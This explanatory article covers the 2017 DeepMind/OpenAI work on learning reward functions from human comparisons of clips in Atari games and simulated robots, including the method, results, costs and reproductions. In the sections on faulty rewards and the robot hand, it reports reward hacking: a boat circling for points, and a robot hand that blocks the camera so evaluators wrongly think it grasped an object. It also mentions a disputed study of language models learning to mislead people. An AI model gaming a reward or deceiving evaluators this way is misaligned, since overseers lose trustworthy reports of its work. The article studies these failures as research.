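# DeepMind's Reward Modeling Agenda and Preference Learning in Atari Games

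## Background: reward functions, Atari games and the collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI

Reward modeling trains an AI system toward a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behavior, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the system learns by trial and error to behave in ways the reward model rates highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train programs that played Atari video games and moved simulated robots without access to a score. The paper was a collaboration between DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), DeepMind researchers proposed the method as a general way to build AI systems that do what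 their users intend, even on tasks that people cannot judge without help.

### Agents, rewards and experience

The trial-and-error part is reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game. At each step it receives an observation (the current screen, say), chooses an action (a joystick position) and gets back a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions from observations is its policy, and the rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. Most algorithms give later rewards a little less weight. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the agent maximizes the expected value of

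r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.995 for their simulated robots, so that a reward 100 steps away counted for about 61 percent of an immediate one.

The agent can learn from the reward how well it did, but not which action would have been right. The reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it. In the Atari game Seaquest, for instance, a player must pick up a swimmer and return to the surface before the air runs out. There are also far too many possible action sequences to search exhaustively. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) calculated in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that searching one second ahead, with 18 possible joystick actions on each of 60 frames, would take about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps. The agent instead tries actions many times and gradually favors those that tend to precede reward.

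According to Christiano and colleagues, learning a good Atari policy takes thousands of hours of play. The software of Bellemare and colleagues runs the games at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times normal speed, so a computer can play a thousand hours in ten. A person would need 25 forty-hour weeks to watch and rate the same amount of play. Accordingly, the large successes of reinforcement learning before 2017 came in domains where a program could compute the reward at every step.

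### When the reward function is wrong

Most tasks do not come with such a program, and writing one can be awkward even when the task is easy to recognize. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the joint work, describes how researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. Their formula multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grew with its height and, more weakly, with two other measurements. It worked, but they judged the backflip much less elegant than the one the robot learned from human judgments. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how to construct a suitable reward function from a robot's sensor readings at all.

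A reward function that looks right but is wrong can be a worse problem than having none. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the points would reflect finishing. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

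DeepMind (2020) later described this as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal. In OpenAI's first-hand account, however, the reward was the game's own score. That makes the example somewhat more worrying, because the researchers used a scoring rule that already worked for human players rather than one they had improvised.

The boat is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through behavior its designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) says this happens when an easy solution formally maximizes the objective but perverts the spirit of what the designer wanted. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, because good cleaning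 goes along with heavy bleach use, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Neither case is a malfunction, because the learning algorithm treats a flaw in the reward like any other feature of the environment.

Amodei and colleagues thought these cases had a common cause and were not just individual designers' mistakes that better reward functions would fix. Designers often cannot measure the thing they care about, so they reward something that correlates with it, and the correlation breaks once an agent optimizes hard for the reward. They also warned that learning the reward function, as reward modeling does, would not by itself remove the difficulty. A learned function of many inputs may give absurdly high values for some combinations of them, and an agent that maximizes the function is likely to find those combinations.

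### Why Atari games

Researchers need an independent measure of success to tell whether an agent has learned the intended goal or hacked a learned reward, and Atari games provide one. The Atari 2600 console went on sale in 1977, and developers made over 500 games for it, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventure games. Bellemare and colleagues built a common interface to these games, the Arcade Learning Environment, which gives the agent a 160-by-210-pixel image and computes the reward from the change in score between frames. They wanted test domains that were varied, interesting and designed by someone other than the experimenter, so that nobody could tailor the task to the method.

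*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) made Atari games a standard test. DeepMind's researchers trained a neural network to play seven of them from raw pixels, using the same architecture and learning algorithm for each. The network beat all earlier reinforcement learning methods on six games and an expert human player on three. Christiano and colleagues used the same seven games in 2017, so they had established results to compare with.

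Atari games are useful for research on learned rewards because experimenters can hide the game's score from the agent, train it on human judgments instead, and then use the score to measure how well it did. Ending the game when the player fails also gives the agent information about the goal, so Christiano and colleagues removed the signals for a lost life and for the end of a game. To the agent, each game became one continuous episode, and human feedback was its only guidance.

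The true score is a good but imperfect check. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that in some games an agent can maximize its score by looping through small rewards, as the boat did, while ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. In the original tests by Bellemare and colleagues, a policy of doing nothing got the best results in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. A high true score therefore shows that the agent learned what the game rewards, but in a few games a person would not call the result good play.

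Atari games have since stopped being much of a test of raw ability. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across 57 of them to 2020. This hardly matters for the 2017 and 2018 experiments, which used the games to measure how much of a goal people could convey through feedback.

### Other ways to convey a goal

People can also show an agent what they want through a demonstration, a recording of a human performing the task. In imitation learning, the agent copies the demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function that would explain the demonstration, then trains on that function. Both methods need someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which a person may be unable to control well enough to demonstrate anything. Palan, Landolfi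 and colleagues (2019) also reported in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics.

A person can also rate the agent's behavior as it acts. TAMER, a framework that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, fits a reward function to such ratings. Its experiments used settings that were much simpler than Atari and let an agent learn the desired policy fairly quickly. In some other systems of this kind, the agent learns only while the trainer gives feedback, which rules out any task that takes thousands of hours to learn.

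Judging which of two behaviors is better asks less of people than either demonstrating or scoring. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarm robotics in mind, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. Their procedure is a loop. The agent demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the agent updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy to show. The estimate is a weighted sum,

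J(u) = ⟨w, u⟩

where u lists the fraction of time that the agent spent in each of a set of situations and w holds the learned weights. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small test problems, one about driving a car up a hill and one about scheduling cancer treatment.

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked an expert to compare short runs that began from the same state. They assumed the expert had a target policy in mind, estimated it with Bayesian inference, and chose each question to be as informative as possible. They tested the method on four benchmark problems.

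Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their own method follows the basic approach of Akrour's group and collects feedback much as Wilson's group did. They were also specific about what had kept the earlier work small:

- Akrour's group worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where a weighted sum of features could stand in for the reward. A screen of 33,600 pixels offers no such ready-made features.
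- Akrour's group asked people to compare whole runs of behavior. Switching to clips of one or two seconds let the 2017 team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time.
- Wilson's group needed to reset the environment to a state of its choosing, and its "human" feedback came from its own statistical model. Nobody knew whether the method would work with real people.

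Another limitation is that each comparison yields very little information, and no change of scale removes it. Palan and colleagues called preference learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous, high-dimensional function from yes-or-no answers. Before 2017, it was unclear whether a few thousand such answers could be enough for an Atari game.

### The collaboration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, a Google research group that was then separate from DeepMind. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) explained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical, and that he and his co-authors wanted problems that people could study on real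 machine learning systems.

One of the paper's five problems, which Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight, leads almost directly to the work of 2017. The true objective for the cleaning robot might be how happy its user would be after a few hours of inspecting the office, but nobody can spend those hours on every training example. The agent has to learn from rare careful evaluations and frequent quick ones. They suggested studying a version in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps, and the first solution on their list was to train a model that predicts the reward on the other steps. They proposed starting with simple control tasks, then moving to Atari, and eventually having a human supply the rewards for something like robot locomotion.

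The 2017 study did much of this, using comparisons instead of reward values. Christiano and Amodei, who were both at OpenAI by then, wrote it with their colleague Tom Brown and with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) announced the paper in *Learning through human feedback* on June 12, 2017, as the first result of a collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI on technical AI safety. OpenAI published its own announcement a day later and credited DeepMind's safety team. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Amodei said that the results were so far limited to very simple environments, but that he hoped the approach would help with jobs such as driving, writing and technical support, where a reward is hard to quantify.

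Two more papers followed in November 2018. One added human demonstrations to the Atari experiments and looked more closely at how agents exploit a learned reward. The other, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the research agenda.

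## How the 2017 system learned a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues built their system from two neural networks, the policy and the reward model. Both began with random weights, and everything the system learned about the goal came from a person choosing between two clips at a time.

### Three processes in parallel

Three processes ran at the same time, each at its own pace:

1. The policy acted in the environment. The reward model computed a reward for every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make the sum of these predicted rewards as large as possible.
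2. The system cut pairs of short clips from the agent's behavior and sent them to a person, who said which was better.
3. A supervised learning algorithm adjusted the reward model to fit the person's answers, and the updated reward model went back into the first process.

This arrangement takes little human time because the reward model grades nearly all of the agent's behavior. In an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons, people watched 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, which is 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.5 percent. The announcement by Leike and colleagues gave a lower figure, around 0.1 percent. OpenAI reported that the robot backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

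The reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well and had already worked with changing rewards in other research. They used two such methods, advantage actor-critic for Atari and trust region policy optimization for the robots. They mostly kept settings that worked for ordinary reinforcement learning, but they worried that the robot algorithm would explore too little once the reward shifted, so they adjusted its bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.

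The reward model was small. For Atari, its input was the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It passed them through four convolutional layers (the standard kind for images) and a layer of 64 units to produce a single number. For the robots, it used two layers of 64 units.

### What the annotators saw and were told

The annotators were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They watched two clips side by side and could answer left, right, tie or "can't tell". The clips lasted 1.7 seconds for Atari and 1.5 seconds for the robots, and each answer took three to five seconds on average.

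Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it, because a short clip often makes little sense to someone who has never played. They were then told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", with a line or two for each game explaining what that meant. In Seaquest, for example, shooting fish and enemy submarines and picking up divers was good, while running out of air or getting hit was very bad. The robot instructions were more exact. For the one-legged Hopper, the first priority was that a particular joint move to the right, and the joint's height was the tiebreaker.

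Contractors were told to judge only the events they saw in each clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had left or which level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, that counted as average play, but a clip that might contain even one frame of it dying was definitely bad. The two clips almost never started from the same state, as Christiano and colleagues noted in the published version of the paper, so without these rules a contractor might have given the agent credit for a lucky position. Such judgments would also have been hard for the reward model to predict, because its input was only four screens at a time.

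The agent can learn to act for the long term even if the annotator judges only visible events. The reinforcement learning algorithm adds up future rewards, so it can learn that an unremarkable position is valuable because good events tend to follow it.

The researchers' instructions defined what counted as good, mostly in line with the game's scoring, so the annotators' comparisons conveyed that goal to the agent rather than their own tastes. This is a sensible way to test whether comparisons can convey a known goal, but it doesn't show how well the method would work if annotators had to infer the goal or disagreed about it.

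### From answers to rewards

The system stored each answer as a pair of clips and a label μ = (μ₁, μ₂). The label was (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. The system discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

A label concerns a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The link between them is a formula for how likely a person is to prefer one clip over the other. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

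P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from pairwise comparisons. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the probability that one beats the other. Here, a difference of 1 in summed reward means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the person prefers the clip with the higher total. The formula weights every step in a clip equally, so it assumes the person does not care when in the clip something happens. It simplifies how people choose, but it allows the reward model to be trained from comparisons alone.

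Training adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

where the sum runs over the stored comparisons. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the answer that the person chose.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for the first clip and 0.2 for the second. Then P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. Christiano and colleagues did not use this number directly, because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept this assumption and wrote the corrected probability as 0.9P + 0.05, which in the example is 0.708. The loss for this pair then depends on the answer:

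| Answer | Loss without the correction | Loss with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| Second clip is better | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| Tie | 0.813 | 0.788 |

If the person prefers the first clip, training raises the predicted rewards in that clip and lowers those in the other. If the person prefers the second, training does the reverse, and more strongly, because the model gave that answer a lower probability. In the uncorrected formula, the size of the gradient on each clip's summed reward equals the probability the model gave to the answer the person did not choose, which is 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second. If the person calls a tie, training moves the two sums closer together.

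Each label compares whole clips without identifying which of the 25 steps made one better, so training adjusts the predicted reward for every step. But a shot that hits an enemy ship will appear in many preferred clips, while background scenery appears equally often in preferred and rejected clips. Over thousands of comparisons, the network can fit the labels only by assigning the reward to the hit.

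The 10 percent correction makes little difference in the example, but it matters a lot when the two sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person chooses the clip with the lower sum, the loss is 10 without the correction and only about 3 with it. A single mistaken label therefore cannot distort the reward model badly. The drawback is that a correct label also has very little effect when the reward model is very confident and wrong.

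### What comparisons leave open

The predicted probability depends only on the difference S₁ − S₂. Adding 5 to the reward of every step would raise both sums by 125 for Atari clips of 25 steps and leave every prediction unchanged. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of ambiguity in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two reward functions produce the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. They also pointed out that this is harmless as long as both lead to the same behavior. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, because every policy's total changes by the same amount, but it can change the best policy greatly in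 a task that the agent can end.

Doubling every reward in the example would raise the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, so the labels carry some information about the scale of the rewards. That scale reflects how consistently the annotator chooses. It does not affect which policy is best, because doubling all rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore treated the scale as arbitrary.

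Reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the reward, because larger rewards cause larger changes to the policy. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 0.05 for Atari and 1 for the robots. The Atari value let them keep the settings they used for training on the real score.

The relative sizes of rewards are harder to recover. Ibarz and colleagues observed that comparing a clip with a reward of 10 to one with a reward of 11 produces the same label as comparing it to one with a reward of 100. To learn that 100 is much more than 11, the reward model must be trained on pairs of clips that connect the two through values in between.

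### Fitting a network to a few thousand labels

A neural network trained on a few thousand labels can easily memorize them without learning what they have in common. Overfitting is especially harmful in a reward model because the agent will seek out whatever the model overrates. Christiano and colleagues used several methods to limit overfitting.

The researchers normally trained three reward models and averaged their outputs. Each model was trained on its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. As a result, the models tended to make different mistakes, and averaging cancelled some of them. The researchers normalized each model's outputs before averaging so that the model with the largest numbers would not dominate.

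For each model they also held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37 percent, to test its predictions. They adjusted the strength of regularization, a penalty on large network weights that favors simpler functions, to keep the loss on the held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data. As Ibarz and colleagues described the rule, the penalty grows when the held-out loss is above that range, a sign of memorizing, and shrinks when it is below it, a sign that the network could fit the data more closely. In Atari the researchers added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any one of them.

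### Which clips to show, and when

The system also used the three reward models to choose which pairs to ask the person about. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed from the agent's latest behavior, had each model predict the person's answer, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

OpenAI's announcement described these as the pairs where the agent is most uncertain which clip is better, but the models can be uncertain without disagreeing. Suppose the three models give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being better. A person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the average is the same, but the models agree that the clips are about equally good, and a person may well call it a tie.

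Christiano and colleagues called selecting pairs by disagreement a crude approximation, and it made results worse in some of their tasks. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be to the agent. Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing pairs at random because selection by disagreement brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates.

Choosing questions by uncertainty has worked better since. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at Google DeepMind, collecting feedback throughout training and using an uncertainty estimate to help choose the questions. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional system that used 200,000, all collected before training began. Other changes to the algorithm contributed to this gain, so it can't all be credited to question selection. The answers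 also came from a larger reward model standing in for people, which generated them with the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner used the same formula to interpret them, so its assumption about how the answers were chosen was exactly right, which is unlikely with real people.

Timing involved a tradeoff. Early labels give the agent a sensible reward to start from, but the reward model also needs labels on the new situations that the agent reaches as it improves. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, and then labeled at a rate roughly proportional to

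5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy and the rate fell sooner. With human annotators these schedules were only approximate, since contractors worked at uneven speeds.

In Atari, the reward model went through 200 rounds of training on the first comparisons before the agent began to learn. The researchers wanted to keep the agent from learning a bad policy that it could not recover from. An agent that trains on random rewards may settle into a pointless habit. Its clips will then show little else, so the annotator will have no better behavior to prefer.

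Finally, the Atari reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 labels. The researchers wanted new labels to count for more because they are a small share of a large collection and may come from situations quite unlike the earlier ones. The drawback was that by the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the model no longer trained on the first 2,500, including every comparison of random play. Ibarz and colleagues later kept all the labels.

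### Removing hints about the goal

Christiano and colleagues covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle in all seven Atari games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. With the score visible, the reward model might have learned to predict reward from the score rather than from the play, and the experiment would have shown little about learning from human judgments.

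Later work suggests that this precaution was necessary. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models on games with the score visible, then blurred different parts of the screen to see which ones affected the output. In Seaquest, the score display had the most consistent effect, and removing it made the model's predictions much noisier. In Breakout, the output depended mainly on the ball, apparently because the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful. These models learned from the games' exact rewards rather than from comparisons, but comparison labels computed from the true score would offer the same shortcut.

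The end of a game is a less obvious hint, and Christiano and colleagues hid it from the Atari agent too. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, noted that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 for dying is enough for a high score in Breakout. The undetermined constant therefore becomes a problem when the agent can end the episode. A reward model whose outputs are all slightly positive will teach the agent to survive, and one whose outputs are all slightly negative will teach it to die quickly, even if both fit the comparisons equally well. The developers of imitation, a software library for reward learning, warn that in some common test environments the task reduces to learning one bit, the sign of the reward. By default, the library blocks this kind of algorithm when episodes vary in length.

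In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced early endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, for example by falling over. When they computed labels from the true score, they added a similar penalty for the end of a game, except in Pong. The agent had to learn about all these penalties from comparisons.

The researchers also helped the method by removing the penalty for large torques from the true score in the standard robot tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see torques. The robot experiments therefore provide evidence only about goals that an observer can judge by eye.

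Even without these signals, a game's design can lead an agent to score points it was not trained to seek. Burda and colleagues trained agents with no score and no end-of-episode signal, rewarding them only for reaching situations that they predicted badly. The better of their two main versions outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, dying sends the agent back to an opening it has seen many times, so an agent that seeks novelty learns to stay alive. Beating random play is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned a goal from people. A better test is how close it comes to the performance of an agent trained on the true score, and whether more labels narrow the gap.

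## What the 2017 system learned on simulated robots and seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison on eight simulated robot tasks and on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 study. For each task they trained some agents directly on the true score, some on human labels, and some on synthetic labels, which a program produced by checking which of two clips had the higher true score. The synthetic labels were always correct, so those runs show how well the method works with a perfect annotator. If both clips had the same score, as often happened in games where points are rare, the program recorded a tie.

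For the robots, people gave 700 labels per task, and the program gave 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. For Atari, people gave 5,500 labels per game. The paper's description of the Atari experiments repeats the robot counts for synthetic labels, evidently by mistake, since its results are for 3,300 and 5,500 synthetic labels.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Repeating the same deep reinforcement learning experiment can give quite different results, so a small difference between human and synthetic labels on any one task means little. One of the paper's authors, rather than an outsider, labeled two of the robot tasks because time was short.

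### Eight simulated robots

In five of the tasks, a robot had to move (the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and the four-legged Ant). In Reacher, an arm had to move a point on the arm close to a target. Of the last two tasks, one was to keep a single pendulum upright and the other a double pendulum. Christiano and colleagues included the single pendulum for comparison with earlier research on learning from preferences, which used problems of about the same complexity.

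With 700 labels, the agents did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents trained on the true score. Their training was less stable and varied more between runs, but average performance was about the same. Human labels were as efficient as synthetic ones at best and half as efficient at worst, when a person had to answer about twice as many questions as the program for the same result.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true score, which is surprising because the labels contain no information that the true score lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped. A reward model tends to assign positive reward to whatever usually comes before a high score, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system as a side project in 2018, saw a possible sign of this in Pong. The reward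 model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game awards a point only when the ball gets past a paddle. In the robot tasks, however, the agents that learned from a reward model also had an adjusted bonus for varying their actions, so better shaping may not be the whole explanation.

On Ant, human labels did much better than synthetic ones. The researchers instructed the contractors to prioritize standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. The true score also included a bonus for staying upright, but this hand-written bonus helped the agent less. The advantage therefore came from the researchers' instructions, which in effect had the contractors teach a slightly different goal from the one in the true score.

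The robot tasks were an easy test in one respect, because their true scores are simple formulas, at most quadratic in quantities such as position and velocity. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks, but they used a neural network because they also wanted to teach goals that no simple formula describes.

### Seven Atari games

In Atari the reward model has to work out from the screen what matters, and the results were more mixed. With synthetic labels they were as follows:

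| Game | Compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Equal or close with only 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Equal or close with only 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Nearly equal in the end, but slower to learn |
| Qbert | Nearly equal in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal; scored about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels |
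| Enduro | Hard to learn by either method |

On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or labeled at an uneven pace, which could concentrate labels on similar clips from the same short period of training.

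The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which the player changes the color of blocks by jumping on them while avoiding enemies and the edge. The agent never got past the first level with human labels. It did nearly as well with synthetic labels as with training on the true score, so the algorithm could learn the game, and the problem was probably the human judgments. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing. A program can count the points in 1.7 seconds of play exactly, but a person has to spot which blocks changed color in each of two clips.

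In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the true score. The agent is supposed to overtake other cars, but it rarely does so when driving at random, so the score gives it little to learn from. Synthetic labels have the same problem, because most pairs of clips show no successful overtaking. People tended to favor any progress toward passing a car, which gave the agent a series of easier steps to learn. The agent trained on human labels outperformed the same type of algorithm trained on the true score, and Leike and colleagues described the result as superhuman. But DQN, a different DeepMind algorithm, reached a comparable level from the score alone.

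Leike and colleagues wrote in their announcement that the method failed to work at all in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout. That is a harsher assessment than the paper's. The paper reported substantial improvement in both games with synthetic labels, so the announcement may have been referring only to the runs with human labels.

### Goals without a score

The method is most useful for tasks that have no score, but on those tasks Christiano and colleagues could not measure success as they did on the benchmarks. They described a goal in words, gave feedback according to it, and published videos of the resulting behavior. Because they gave this feedback themselves, these results are weaker evidence of what non-experts can teach than the benchmark results are.

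They taught three behaviors:

- Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time and then repeating the flip. This took 900 labels and less than an hour of human time, compared with two hours for the hand-written reward function.
- Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 labels in under an hour.
- In Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 labels and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it.

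The backflip became the best-known result, but the Enduro experiment is arguably stronger evidence that the agent learned the goal from the labels. The agent kept level with other cars even though the game awards points for overtaking them. It had trouble when the scenery changed, which suggests that what it had learned still depended partly on how the road looked during training.

### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

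OpenAI described a failure on another task, in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators, who saw only the camera's view, thought it was holding the object.

Here the reward model may have predicted the evaluators' judgments accurately, but the judgments were wrong. In the CoastRunners boat race, by contrast, the reward left out part of what people wanted. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, since each convincing imitation would have counted as another success. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew its cause.

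In an Atari game, researchers could detect such a trick from the hidden score, which would stay low even as annotators approved of the agent's play. They have no such check when the goal exists only in the evaluator's head. OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of which behaviors look correct.

The question matters more now that the method is used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats the 2017 paper as its primary reference. Whether such training also teaches language models to mislead people is disputed. One study reported this effect in question answering and programming, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, found problems with the experiments and failed to replicate the result in the one setting it tested.

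### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the system one at a time. All of these tests used synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. In the most striking failure, collecting labels only at the start of training could produce Pong agents that kept up endless rallies.

On the robot tasks, training on single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same results. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to judge them. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Judging time for longer clips grew roughly in proportion to their length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time was roughly proportional to length, which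 were one or two seconds long.

Another test replaced comparisons with numerical targets. The program gave the exact total score of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, even though a number carries much more information than a choice between two clips, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, the two approaches gave different results on individual games, but neither was better overall.

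This test gave numerical scores an advantage because the program's scores were perfectly consistent. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. The case for comparisons would probably have been even stronger with human scores, but the paper includes no experiment on this.

The evidence on choosing comparison pairs by disagreement among reward models is mixed. The test that removed the ensemble also chose pairs at random, since measuring disagreement requires more than one model, so it could not isolate the benefit of averaging. In Rahtz's early experiments, random pairs seemed to give a higher chance of success. *PEBBLE* (2021), which introduced a more efficient successor to the 2017 method, found that choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot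 but did no better on two simpler tasks. The choice of pairs may matter only when a task is hard enough that most random pairs teach the reward model little.

### What it cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that each Atari run used about $25 of computing, based on one day's use of a machine that cost around $700 a month. Collecting 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of labor, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would gain little, since the computing already cost nearly as much as the labor.

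"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also estimated that learning a reward model reduced human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. The exact factor depends on whether one counts labels or the steps people watched. An Atari run used one label for about every 9,000 of the agent's steps, but people watched about 0.5 percent of the steps, or one in 200.

The dollar figures cover a single run of a working system, not the cost of developing it. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, reported spending about $850 on computing, on top of free computing time on a university cluster. The project took eight months instead of the expected three, and most of the work was debugging.

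### Independent reproductions

Rahtz reproduced a small part of the results. With synthetic labels, one agent learned to move a dot to the middle of a square and another learned to play Pong. With human labels, an agent learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro. That took about two and a half hours, including an hour to collect 500 labels on random behavior. Rahtz used a version of the game with a time limit so that the weather never changed, because a changing background could have made the reward model less accurate.

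Rahtz's version used only one reward model, chose pairs at random, asked for labels at a constant rate and left out the correction for random answers. It still worked, so these features are not essential on simple tasks. Rahtz also questioned how much evidence of generalization the Enduro result provides. By the end, the labels covered nearly every position a car could have on the track, so the reward model might have been memorizing examples.

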